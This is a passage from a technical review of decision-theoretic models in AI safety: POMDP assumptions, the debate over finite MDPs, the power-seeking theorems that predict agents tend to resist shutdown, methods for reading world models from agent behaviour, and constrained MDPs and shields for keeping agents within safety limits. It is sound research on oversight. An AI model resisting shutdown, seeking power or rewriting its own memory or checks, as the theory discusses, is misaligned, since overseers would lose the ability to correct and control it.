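The textbook model assumes that the transition probabilities T and observation probabilities O stay fixed over time. Real networks change when administrators install software, and attackers change their methods when a defence works. One of the simulated networks that McFadden and colleagues use has two kinds of attacker, one that heads straight for the critical server and one that tries to take over the whole network on the way. Suppose a defence stops the first 95% of the time and the second 60% of the time. If testers use both equally often, they will measure a success rate of 77.5%. Once attackers learn that the second method works better and all switch to it, the rate drops to 60%. Any claim that an agent will fail as rarely in use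 as it did in tests therefore assumes fixed dynamics. We can always restore the assumption formally by including the attackers' methods, and how they revise them, in the hidden state. But then nobody knows the transition probabilities, and the old tests provide little evidence about them.

A POMDP also has only one agent. Everyone else is part of the environment, which responds to the agent's actions but not to its policy. In practice, people and other AI systems may be able to study the policy itself. For example, suppose a monitoring agent can inspect one of two servers each hour. In a POMDP, an agent with perfect memory never needs to randomise. But an intruder who has worked out a deterministic schedule will always use the server that isn't being inspected, whereas an agent that tossed a coin each hour would catch the intruder half the time. McFadden and colleagues left multi-agent systems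 out of their review because these need a different formulation. If an agent will later work alongside others that adapt to it, a claim that it is safe because it behaved well on its own relies on the single-agent assumption.

The textbook assumption is that the reward depends only on the current state and action. The language-agent papers depart from this by scoring whole attempts, though including the history in the state restores the assumption. Rules about *how* an agent does something also require the state to include the relevant history. Suppose an agent may delete a file only after asking permission. Two attempts can reach the same state and delete the same file, although the agent asked in only one of them. A penalty that depends on the state and action will be the same for both unless the state records whether the agent asked. A proof that an agent keeps its expected penalties below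 a limit may therefore not show whether it follows the rule.

Most algorithms also assume that the agent receives the reward during training. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) drops this assumption. Its agent does not perceive the reward but can estimate it through an experiment, which may be costly. For example, a medical agent might need to order a blood test to find out whether a treatment worked. If someone claims that training will correct bad behaviour because such behaviour earns less reward, that claim depends on somebody running these tests.

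Many guarantees about learning also require that the agent can recover from its mistakes, either because it can return to earlier states or because someone resets the environment. The definitions of an MDP and a POMDP don't include this requirement. These guarantees usually limit the agent's *regret*, which is how much less reward it earns than it could have earned with the best policy. For example, a machine might have two buttons, one that makes it pay 1 per step forever and one that breaks it for good, and the agent doesn't know which is which. Whatever learning algorithm it uses, the agent first presses the left button with some probability p and the right one otherwise. It therefore breaks the machine with probability p if the left button is the bad one, and 1 − p if the right one is. At least one of these probabilities is one half or more, so in that case the expected regret after 1,000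 steps is at least 500.

*Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees* (2025) studies agents in MDPs without resets, where some states may be impossible to return to. At each step, the agent may ask a mentor what the mentor would do. Regret is how much less reward the agent earns than the mentor would from the same starting state. The paper notes that finding a good policy is futile if the agent causes a catastrophe along the way. This is the main weakness of any claim that an agent is safe because it will eventually learn to avoid catastrophes.

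It can be hard to tell whether a result assumes that the agent can recover from mistakes. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017) gives a result about agents that can leave decisions to an advisor. Michael Cohen commented that it seemed to apply only to ergodic MDPs, where, roughly, the agent can always get back to any state. But the sentence that prompted the comment requires only that the agent can reach every state from its starting state. The broken machine meets this condition even though the agent cannot leave it, so the sentence by itself does not rule out irreversible mistakes.

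Finally, both models separate the agent from its environment. The agent receives observations and chooses actions, but no action directly rewrites its memory or policy. This assumption fails for a coding agent that runs on a computer it can modify, because the agent might overwrite the notes that serve as its memory or stop its own process. The argument by Cassandra and colleagues that an agent cannot gain reward by fooling itself depends on this separation, because an agent that can edit its notes can change what it "believes" without new evidence. Claims that an agent will keep following the policy that passed its tests also depend on it. Designers can treat the notes as part of the environment, but some program still has to choose the next action, and the agent may be able to change that program too.

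### Should safety theory start from finite MDPs?

In the forum post *How important are MDPs for AGI (Safety)?*, Michael Cohen argues against treating finite MDPs as the natural starting point for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems with broadly human-level abilities or better. His argument is mostly about planning. A finite MDP helps a planner because it can store the value of each state instead of recalculating it. With 4 actions and 20 steps, there are about a trillion possible action sequences, but if they all pass through the same 100 states, the planner needs to consider only about 8,000 combinations of state, action and step. However, Cohen expects that a highly capable agent would succeed mainly by never considering most of those trillion sequences at all, and the MDP does not explain how it would do that. A neural network that estimates values may perform very well,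 but most of its success could be due to a clever method inside the network.

Cohen suggests using the entire history as the state instead. When another commenter asks whether the Markov property is the problem, Cohen replies that the finite number of states is a bigger concern, because the real world is not a finite MDP and modeling it as one may leave out information. But Cohen calls the original argument "small" and "very disputable", and the post says only that finite MDPs have modest benefits, not that using them does damage.

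Vanessa Kosoy defends finite MDPs because regret bounds are easier to prove for them and because some of the algorithms and proof techniques extend to MDPs with continuous states. Researchers may also be able to combine these methods with an algorithm that learns to map histories to a finite set of states. The mapping need not be exact, since any practical algorithm has to work with approximate models anyway.

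Cohen and Kosoy also disagree about how much continuous states add. Cohen guesses that if the state space is bounded and the transitions change smoothly, a continuous MDP is not much more powerful than a finite one. Kosoy answers that any POMDP becomes a continuous MDP once we treat beliefs as states, and that POMDPs are far harder to solve. With discounting, a finite MDP built on a grid of beliefs can approximate this continuous MDP as closely as desired, but it may be far too large to use. For 10 hidden states, a grid that rounds probabilities to the nearest tenth has 92,378 beliefs, and one that rounds to the nearest hundredth has about 4 trillion.

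Cohen and Kosoy disagree most sharply about irreversible actions. Cohen considers regret bounds unrealistic for AGI because no action in the real world is fully recoverable. Cohen adds that an agent could meet such a bound by asking an optimal teacher about every action, but that this agent would be useless. That objection is much weaker if the agent's questions become rare as it learns. Kosoy replies that some regret bounds require only some actions to be approximately recoverable. Kosoy also considers good performance where every mistake is recoverable a necessary but not sufficient test, because an algorithm that fails there is a poor candidate for anything harder.

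Alex Turner used MDPs to study instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals tend to seek similar means, such as power. Turner agrees that MDPs are unrealistic, but says that starting with more complex environments would have taken much more time for little benefit, and that MDPs made it easier to reach "the core insights".

Every MDP is also a POMDP in which the observation reveals the state, so if no method can guarantee safety in every MDP, none can guarantee it in every POMDP. A proof that a method is safe in every MDP does not automatically carry over to POMDPs. Finite MDPs are therefore more useful for finding safety problems than for proving that a method solves them. Turner's results describe what optimal policies tend to do. They are neither impossibility results nor safety proofs, so they need to be checked separately.

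Kosoy and Turner would have more support if researchers could add hidden state to existing results, or remove resets, with modest changes to the proofs and the same conclusions. The work on asking for help is a step towards this for resets. Cohen would have more support if conclusions reversed when the state is hidden, or if nearly all the difficulty in the proofs came from features that finite MDPs leave out. Kosoy's second argument would be stronger if experiments showed that a small finite-state model, fitted to a trained agent's past behaviour, could predict what the agent would do in new situations. The value smearing found in POPGym Arcade is some evidence against that argument, since old screens affected those agents' value estimates even in fully observed games.

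## Do results on power-seeking and world models survive hidden state?

Turner's theorems on power-seeking describe optimal policies in finite MDPs and give a reason to expect capable agents to resist being switched off. A second group of theorems, also proved first for fully observed environments, shows that a sufficiently capable agent must have learned how its environment works, which suggests a way to find out what the agent knows. Later versions of both drop the assumption of full observability. The mathematics mostly carries over, but some of the premises become harder to meet.

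### Power as average optimal value

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of the idea of instrumental convergence into mathematics. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. In an MDP, a reward function R can represent a goal, and the optimal value V*_R(s, γ) is the discounted reward that the best policy earns from state s. The average of this value over many reward functions measures how well placed the agent would be in s if we didn't know its goal:

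POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent in a shutdown state stays there forever, so its power is 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent that can settle in either of two states from the next step on will choose the better one, so its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. With ten states to choose from, an agent's power is 10/11.

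These figures depend on how we choose the rewards. If the only goal we consider is being shut down, the shutdown state has the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore take any reward function, or distribution over reward functions, and consider every way of reassigning its rewards to the states. They call the resulting set its *orbit*. An action "tends to be optimal" over another if, in every orbit, it does better at least as often as it does worse.

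Turner and colleagues' main example uses the rules of Pac-Man but not its score. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills it, and the game stays on a "game over" screen forever. If it goes any other way, it can still reach thousands of states where it could remain. Suppose a reward function makes the "game over" state the best place to end up. Swapping that state's reward with the reward of a state that Pac-Man can reach only by surviving produces a new reward function under which surviving is best. Each reward function that favours dying therefore has a partner that favours surviving, so at least half of every orbit favours surviving. Turner and colleagues prove this for agents that maximise their average reward over an endless future. An agent that maximised only its reward at the next step (γ = 0) would ignore the later options, and the tendency would disappear.

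The argument relies on the agent going wherever the reward is now highest. In a fully observed MDP, an optimal agent can do this because it knows which state it is in and where each action is likely to lead. Turner and colleagues expected their main conclusions to generalise but left partial observability to future work.

The theorem doesn't apply to the belief MDP, even though that MDP is fully observed. There are infinitely many beliefs, and the reward for a belief must be an average of the rewards for the underlying states. The averaging rules out most of the reward swaps that the proof needs. Suppose the agent in the tiger problem gets 1 at every step when the tiger is on the left and 0 when it is on the right. If the agent believes with probability p that the tiger is on the left, its expected reward is p. No choice of rewards for the two tiger positions would swap the rewards for the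 beliefs 0.5 and 0.97 while leaving the reward for 0.85 unchanged.

### Dropping optimality

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, found that the argument about power-seeking requires only that changing some setting, such as the reward function, can redirect the agent from one set of outcomes to another. The agent doesn't have to be optimal.

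They illustrate this with three outcomes for Pac-Man: it dies to the ghost, eats a cherry or eats an apple. Suppose the three outcomes have utilities 10, 5 and 0 in some order. There are six possible orders:

| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Ghost |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Ghost |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

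Two orders favour death and four favour survival. Each order that favours death becomes one that favours survival if we swap ghost and cherry, and another if we swap ghost and apple. The first row becomes the third and the last, and the second row becomes the fourth and the fifth. These four rows are all different, so twice as many orders favour survival.

The general theorem works the same way. Let A and B be two sets of outcomes, θ a setting of the decision procedure, and p(B | θ) the probability that the agent ends up in B. The procedure is *n-retargetable* from A to B if, for every setting that favours A, there are n permutations that each turn it into an allowed setting that favours B, and all the resulting settings are different. Turner and Tadepalli prove that every orbit then contains at least n times as many settings that favour B as settings that favour A.

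The theorem can apply even to an agent that is far from rational. If a number from 1 to 6 controls the agent, and the agent runs into the ghost only when the number is 1, the agent is 5-retargetable towards survival. An agent that runs into the ghost whatever its settings isn't retargetable, so the theorem does not apply to it.

The theorem is stated without reference to states or observations, so hidden state can't make it false. Applying it to a particular agent still requires first showing that the agent is retargetable.

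Turner and Tadepalli do this for Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores the rooms of a temple. They attach the reward to the screen the agent sees at step 1,000, so it is a function of observations. The screens that can appear only if the agent has left the first room greatly outnumber the others, because they include more rooms, scores and collections of items. For an agent that maximises the reward, n is the number of these screens divided by the number of others, rounded down. With a million of these screens and a thousand others, at least a thousand reward functions would favour leaving for each one that favoured staying.

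This is a limited test of hidden state because the game is deterministic and always starts the same way. An agent that knew the right list of button presses could reach any attainable screen without observing anything. The task would be harder if the agent had to work out its situation along the way.

Real learning algorithms also have to find the outcomes by exploring. Mnih and colleagues' deep Q-network explores too little to leave the first room, whatever the reward for items elsewhere, so changing the reward can't redirect it. A better explorer might stay for a key when keys are worth more than swords, and leave for a sword when the values are swapped. Turner and Tadepalli therefore expect more capable algorithms to be more retargetable. They do not see how to apply the theorem to POMDPs with infinitely many states. Finite POMDPs may not be easier, because the agent still has infinitely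 many possible beliefs and may have too little information to respond to a change in its reward.

### Counting states and counting observations

The action that is optimal for most permutations of a reward function can change when the reward depends on observations instead of states. Suppose a robot must choose between a warehouse with ten rooms that look identical and an office with three rooms that look different. In both buildings, it can go to any room and stay there. If the reward depends on the room, the best room is in the warehouse for 10 out of every 13 permutations of the rewards. If the reward depends on what the robot sees, there are four possible views and three of them are in the office, so the office is best for three out of every four permutations.

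Whether to count over observations or over states depends on where the reward comes from. *MDPs are not subjective* notes that the "state" a trained policy receives is in practice an encoding of observations, such as game screens. A reward computed from the same screens would support a count over observations. But if people score the robot on what it actually did in the warehouse, two rooms that look identical can earn different rewards, so a count over states is more appropriate.

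Histories can be counted in more than one way too. Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons at each of four steps. At the first step, one button disconnects the screen, which then stays grey. The other keeps it connected, and each later press turns it black or white. Staying connected allows 2³ = 8 sequences of screens and disconnecting allows one, so counting screen sequences favours staying connected. If the agent's goal may also depend on which buttons it presses, each first choice allows eight sequences of presses and screens, and the tendency to stay connected disappears.

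*Counting arguments in AI safety* compares this kind of problem to the puzzle of choosing a random chord of a circle. The chance that the chord is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle drawn inside the circle is 1/3 if we choose its two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose its distance from the centre, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint. "Choose at random" has no single meaning until we specify how the choice is made, which for an AI system depends on its design and training.

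### When the agent can't tell which action keeps its options open

Even if everyone agrees on what to count, an agent may lack the information to act on its goal. Suppose Pac-Man stands in front of two doors. One leads to the ghost, and the other to a room where Pac-Man can choose between the cherry and the apple. The ghost, cherry and apple again have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in one of the six orders. Pac-Man knows the order but may not know which door is which.

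If it knows, it dies under two of the six orders, as in the table. If it has no idea, both doors have the same expected utility whatever the order, so it may as well toss a coin, and it dies half the time. With a hint that is right 85% of the time, an agent that wants to live follows the hint and dies with probability 0.15, while an agent that wants to die does so with probability 0.85:

(4/6 × 0.15) + (2/6 × 0.85) ≈ 0.38

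| What the agent knows about the doors | Chance of death, averaged over the six orders |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% |
| A hint that is right 85% of the time | 38% |
| Everything | 33% |

The counting theorem holds in the first row only because neither outcome is ever more likely than the other. Retargetability fails because changing the utilities never changes what the agent does.

Hidden state can also make it more valuable to keep options open. Suppose shutting down is worth 6 to an agent, while staying on lets it choose between two boxes, one worth 10 and the other worth 0. If it must choose without knowing which is which, staying on is worth 5, so shutting down is better. If it will find out before choosing, staying on is worth 10. A fully informed agent would also stay on, since it could go straight to the better box. In this example, not knowing which box is better removes the agent's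 incentive to stay on, but expecting to find out restores it.

Whether hidden state makes power-seeking more or less likely therefore depends on what the agent can find out, and on whether it can do so before it has to give up its options. The two-door example also suggests that better information might make an agent more likely to avoid shutdown, even if its goals stayed the same.

### What a count of goals can predict

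The main objection to the power-seeking theorems is that they count possible reward functions, which doesn't show how likely a developer is to end up with one of them. This objection applies with or without hidden state. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that counting gives every permutation the same weight, although some may be more likely to arise in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Such counts can mislead in machine learning. Nearly all functions that fit a set of training examples give wrong answers on new examples, yet trained networks often get new examples right, because training does not pick functions at random.

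*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) illustrates this objection with a person who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these values is mathematically possible, but the person is not lucky to have decent values, because upbringing and reflection do not assign values by shuffling them. Adding blackmail and murder to the options increases the number of permutations that favour crime, but hardly makes the person more likely to commit a crime. Thorstad expects the same of an agent that can learn values in a reasonably chosen training environment.

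This is a good argument against reading the count as a probability, but it does not show that the probability is low. To conclude that, Thorstad also has to assume that training will reliably teach a capable agent to prefer shutdown to serious harm.

Thorstad's second objection concerns how the environment is described. It replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move around in forever but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. If that prediction is right, developers have an easy way to make agents harmless. If it is wrong because a sensible agent would treat Dreamland much like being switched off, then counting states is a poor way to predict behaviour.

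Observations make the same problem worse. A count over observations treats all of Dreamland as one outcome if every state there shows the agent a blank screen, but it can favour entering if each state shows a different picture. The choice of pictures has no obvious connection with what makes shutdown attractive or unattractive to a capable agent. One answer is that the theorem applies only to states that the agent's training could plausibly reward differently, but that again requires a theory of training.

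Thorstad also points out that avoiding shutdown is much less than seizing power over humanity. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that keeping options open leads to taking resources from others. They define power as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, which an agent might want in order to save whales. Thorstad cites Dmitri Gallow's argument that disempowering humans might even reduce an agent's options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

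Defenders of the theorems have two fairly good replies. Turner and Tadepalli argue that developers want agents they can direct to many different tasks, so the agents' goals will vary widely. This makes retargetability a realistic assumption, although useful tasks are a small and unusual part of all possible reward functions. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) partially defends the wider idea. It finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for many goals, but concludes that the claim often fails to predict behaviour because many of an agent's options cannot be ranked by how much power they bring. The claim is more useful for prediction when an agent could gain absolute or nearly absolute power.

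The theorems are therefore most useful for correcting optimism about shutdown. If an agent plans well and we know nothing about its goal, we should expect it to resist shutdown by default, not only when it has a special reason to. When the agent sees only part of its environment, applying the theorems also requires evidence that it can recognise which actions close off its future options.

### Reading a world model from an agent's choices

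The second group of theorems is about learning an environment's properties from an agent's behaviour. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that anyone who can give a capable agent enough different goals and watch its choices can estimate the transition probabilities of its environment. They call this estimate a *world model*.

The result assumes a finite, fully observed environment in which every state can be reached from every other. An agent receives a goal, such as "reach the kitchen, then immediately go to the hall", or a choice between two such goals. The *depth* of a goal is the number of steps it lists. For every goal up to some depth n, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. If the best policy succeeds 80% of the time and δ is 0.25, the agent must succeed at least 60% of the time.

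The method amounts to offering the agent a series of bets. Take Kaelbling and colleagues' four-square corridor, and suppose we want to know how often an attempt to go east from the first square succeeds. We give the agent this goal: "Make ten attempts. Either succeed at most k times, or succeed more than k times. Show which you have chosen by your first move." The true success rate is 0.9, which gives these probabilities:

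| k | At most k successes | More than k successes | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7% | 93% | More than 7 |
| 8 | 26% | 74% | More than 8 |
| 9 | 65% | 35% | At most 9 |

An optimal agent changes its bet at k = 9. Dividing 9 by the 10 attempts gives 9/10, which in this case is the true rate. An agent that bets well must act as though it knew the odds, so we can infer the odds from its choices without looking inside it.

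With more attempts, the estimate becomes more precise. If P is the true probability and P̂ the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.9, depth 201 (which allows 100 attempts) and δ = 0.2, the error is at most 0.034. The bound is looser relative to P when the event is rare. If P is 0.001 and the agent is optimal, the bound at the same depth is about 0.003, three times P. An agent can therefore meet the theorem's standard without having learned about a rare but disastrous transition.

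The theorem does not cover agents that care only about the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal agent like this need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities. They also trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle goals of greater depth n.

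Richens and colleagues suggest that this method could help with safety. An agent may understand its environment better than the people overseeing it, and the method could recover that knowledge from the agent's behaviour. But their proof covers only fully observed environments, and they leave open what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables to be equally flexible.

### Random policies and hidden states

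Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem in both of the ways the title mentions. The original proof requires a deterministic agent. An agent that randomises may choose the better bet only 70% of the time, so Cifuentes looks at which bet it chooses more often. With N attempts and goals of depth 2N + 1, the new bound is

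|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P)L / N) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N, where L = ln(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ))

The optimality gap δ must now be below one half. An agent that tossed a fair coin for every bet would always achieve at least half of the best possible success rate, whatever the odds. It would meet the standard for δ = 1/2 without knowing anything about the environment. As δ approaches one half, L grows without limit. For P = 0.9 and 100 attempts, the two bounds are:

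| δ | Deterministic agent | Agent that may randomise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.030 | 0.050 |
| 0.2 | 0.034 | 0.059 |
| 0.4 | 0.039 | 0.079 |
| 0.49 | 0.042 | 0.120 |
| 0.5 | 0.042 | No bound |

Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for deterministic agents in fully observed environments. The agent only has to choose between a run of successes and a run of failures of various lengths. The error then shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, which is faster than before.

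The extension to hidden states uses the same bound as for random policies. It covers even environments where every state gives the same observation. There, the agent's choices would reveal the true transition probabilities even though the agent could never tell which state it was in, which seems almost impossible at first.

This happens because the bets have no time limit and each attempt succeeds with probability P regardless of what the agent sees. An agent that moves at random will eventually make all the required attempts, even if it doesn't know when it is making them. In the corridor, a blindfolded agent that wandered at random would get as many successes in ten attempts, on average, as one that saw every square. Only the first move, which places the bet, requires any knowledge.

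The result depends on two features of the set-up. First, the goals refer to true states, so the agent can achieve one without knowing it has. Cifuentes points out that the theorem fails if goals refer to observations instead. If every state looks the same, the best policy for such goals doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so no one could recover them from the policy. Second, the agent gets no reward for speed. In a corridor of 100 squares where every move succeeds, a random walker takes about 10,000 moves to get from one end to the other, while a direct route takes 99. If time mattered, wandering would no longer be optimal, and Cifuentes warns that the theorem might be false.

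### Near-optimal compared with what?

The theorem applies to agents whose success rate is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best policy. In a POMDP, the best policy with access to the state can do far better than the best policy based only on observations. Cifuentes does not specify which one the definition uses, and the choice affects how many agents the theorem covers.

In Singh and colleagues' two-state example, states X and Y look identical, but the right action is A in X and B in Y. If the goal is to make the right first move, a policy that sees the state always succeeds. An agent that sees only the observation must choose A with the same probability q in both states, so it succeeds with probability q from X and 1 − q from Y. At least one of these is no more than one half, so the agent can't meet the standard from both starting states with δ below one half.

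Comparing the agent only with policies that see observations does not help here, because the definition takes the best policy separately for each starting state. "Always choose A" succeeds every time from X, and "always choose B" succeeds every time from Y, though neither policy sees the state. An agent that doesn't know where it starts is compared with both. Taken literally, the definition excludes every agent in this environment, so the theorem is true but applies to none of them.

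The proof uses only one fixed starting state, so we could weaken the definition to match, but then it matters which policies we compare the agent with. Suppose the agent always starts in a lobby, and its first move takes it to X or Y with equal probability. (Some later move must lead back to the lobby, because the theorem requires every state to be reachable from every other.) The goal is to make the right move immediately afterwards. A policy that sees the state always succeeds, while one that sees only observations succeeds half the time. If we compare the agent with policies that see the state, no agent qualifies. If we compare it with policies that see only observations, an agent that always chooses A is optimal for this goal, so the goal doesn't rule it out.

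A better solution is to require good performance only on the bets that the proof uses. For these, both comparisons give the same answer, because a policy that acts at random and ignores its observations already achieves the highest success rate of any policy. The theorem then covers agents that observe only part of the state, in keeping with its title. But these agents need only be good at one narrow kind of bet, so calling them "general" is an exaggeration.

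Even this version would give an overseer only part of the model. The method recovers transition probabilities only for states that the questioner can name, and the questioner can't offer bets on a variable they don't know exists. It also doesn't recover the observation function or the agent's current belief, and both can matter more than the transitions. In the tiger problem, the tiger stays put while the agent listens, so the transition probabilities are little help in predicting when the agent will open a door. For that, we need to know how reliable the agent takes the growls to be and what it has heard so far.

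Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves that strong average performance on a suitable range of tasks with hidden state requires a memory that resembles a belief and can predict future observations. The proof allows for agents that randomise or fall short of optimal. This is closer to what Richens and colleagues left open than Cifuentes's work is, because Cifuentes's random walker needs no memory of its observations. It also fits the evidence that trained networks keep information about hidden states. However, an agent could meet an average standard and still have a badly wrong belief in the rare situations where a mistake would do the most harm.

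## Can an agent be kept within safety limits it cannot see?

Good average performance does not rule out rare disasters, so designers often add explicit safety limits rather than rely on the reward alone. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* covers two standard methods. A *constrained MDP* limits the agent's expected harm over a whole run. A *shield* is a separate component that blocks any action that could lead to a forbidden state. Both are simpler when the agent can see the state.

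### Limiting the expected cost

A constrained MDP adds a cost c(s, a) for each state and action, such as 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The agent must earn as much reward as it can while keeping its expected total cost below a limit d:

E[Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) credits Altman with proving that when the state is visible, some optimal policy uses only the current state and never changes over time. That policy may have to randomise. Suppose a fast route earns 10 at a cost of 8, and a slow route earns 6 at no cost. If the average cost cannot exceed 4, the best policy takes the fast route half the time and earns 8 on average.

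If the model is small and known, a computer can find the best policy by linear programming. The unknowns are how often the agent takes each action in each state, and both the total reward and the total cost are weighted sums of these frequencies. Deep reinforcement learning usually relies on a penalty instead. The agent trains on the reward r − λc, and the algorithm keeps adjusting the penalty's weight:

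λ ← λ + α(measured cost − d)

The weight rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while the agent stays under it, but never drops below zero. This procedure needs no model, so designers can also use it on agents with hidden state, as long as someone can measure the cost during training.

A limit on the average still permits individual accidents. If a crash counts as 1 and the limit is 0.01, one run in a hundred may end in a crash. Kushwaha and colleagues contrast average limits with limits that must hold at every step, such as a motor's maximum torque.

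Hidden state makes the average more misleading. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) describes a rover that must drive through one of two tunnels. Tunnel A offers a higher reward but has a 50% chance of being rocky, which would damage the wheels at a cost of 10. Tunnel B is clear. The limit on expected cost is 5, and the rover's sensor is right 80% of the time.

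The expected cost of tunnel A is 8 if the sensor reports rocks and 2 if it reports clear ground. The two reports are equally likely, so a rover that always takes tunnel A has an expected cost of 5 and stays within the limit. The optimal policy therefore takes tunnel A even after a report of rocks, when the expected cost is over the limit and a safe tunnel is available. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction".

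This happens because the limit applies only once, at the start, so runs with a low expected cost make up for runs with a high one. The same thing can happen when the state is visible, where one remedy is to require every run to stay under the limit. In the cave, this would rule out tunnel A if there were even a tiny chance of rocks. As a compromise, Ho and colleagues propose that after every history, the expected cost so far plus the expected cost still to come must be within the limit. The rover then takes tunnel A only after a report of clear ground, and damages its wheels in 10% of runs instead of 50%. Sensor errors cause the remaining damage.

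### Shielding an agent that cannot see its state

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two places to put a shield. It can give the agent a list of safe actions before each choice, or check the agent's choice and replace it if it is unsafe. Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe the aim as provable safety during both training and use.

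When the state is visible, a computer can build the shield by working backwards. It marks the forbidden states, then keeps marking any state where every action might lead to a marked one, until it finds no more. In each remaining state, the shield allows only the actions that cannot lead to a marked state.

If the state is hidden, the shield doesn't know which state's list applies. Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020), in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*, use the set of all states the agent might be in, which are the states with non-zero probability in its belief. For a rule that only forbids certain states, the method amounts to this:

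1. **Track the set.** After each action and observation, the new set contains every state that the action could have reached from the old set and that could have produced the observation.
2. **Find the safe sets.** Discard every set that contains a forbidden state. Then discard any set in which every action could lead to a discarded set, and repeat until nothing changes.
3. **Filter the actions.** Allow an action only if every set that could result from it is safe.

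Unlike the belief update, this doesn't require probabilities, because the chance of entering a forbidden state must be exactly zero. A dangerous possibility matters equally whether its probability is 0.5 or 0.0001.

An agent can have a safe action in each of two states but no action that is safe in both. Suppose it can only go left or right, and there is a pit on its left in one state and on its right in the other. It can avoid the pit if it knows which state it is in, but if the two look alike, neither move is guaranteed to be safe.

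The rule can also require the agent to reach a goal with probability 1, in which case the shield blocks dead ends too. An agent that keeps trying every allowed action will then eventually reach the goal, though there is no limit on how long this takes.

### A harmless move that the shield must forbid

Consider a robot that starts in the top-left corner of this grid:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
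|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | Start | | | |
| Bottom row | | Goal | Pit | |

A move east or west takes the robot one square with probability 0.9 and two squares with probability 0.1, unless a wall stops it. Moves up and down always work. The robot recognises the goal and the pit on arrival, but all other squares look the same.

The robot goes east. It is now probably in column 2, directly above the goal, where moving down would be harmless and would finish the task. But it might have overshot to column 3, above the pit, so the shield forbids the move. To get to the goal, the robot first has to find out where it is by going all the way to the wall:

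| Move | Columns where the robot might be | Does the shield allow a move down? |
|---|---|---|
| (Start) | 1 | Yes |
| East | 2 or 3 | No |
| East | 3 or 4 | No |
| East | 4 | Yes |
| West | 2 or 3 | No |
| West | 1 or 2 | Yes |

If the robot now moves down, it reaches the goal with probability 0.81. Otherwise, it lands in the bottom-left corner and can go back up and start again. This plan takes about 7.6 moves on average, while a robot that could see its position would need about 2.1. Without a shield, the robot could go east and then down, which takes two moves but ends in the pit 10% of the time.

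*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) describes a trained agent taking this kind of risk. In the paper's Obstacle environment, an agent crosses a grid of traps. It is unsure where it started and how far each move takes it, and it observes only whether it has reached a trap or the exit. At one point, an unshielded deep Q-network estimated the value of going south at 784 and of going west at 733, although going south was dangerous from some of the agent's possible positions. The agent kept going south, hit a trap and received a penalty of 1,000.

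They also trained agents on six such tasks for 5,000 episodes each. An agent could break the safety rule at most once per episode:

| Training | Average violations during training | Average violations afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out | 27 | 5 |

An agent can evidently learn most of what its shield enforces, but the safety guarantee ends when the shield is removed. Giving the agent the set of states it might be in as an extra input helped it learn faster but did not stop it from breaking the safety rule. In fully observable versions of all six tasks, the same algorithm quickly learned the best policy, even without a shield.

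### Building a shield from parts

The number of possible sets grows exponentially with the number of states that look alike. An 8 × 8 version of Obstacle has only 65 states but about 2.9 × 10¹⁷ possible sets. Junges and colleagues use a logic solver to find simple policies that are safe from many sets at once, then reuse those policies to find more such sets, so they don't have to check each set separately. This took 30 seconds for the 8 × 8 grid. The method may miss some safe sets, in which case the shield is stricter than necessary but still safe. Exponential growth remains a problem, and *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (2026) describes computing all the safe sets as demanding.

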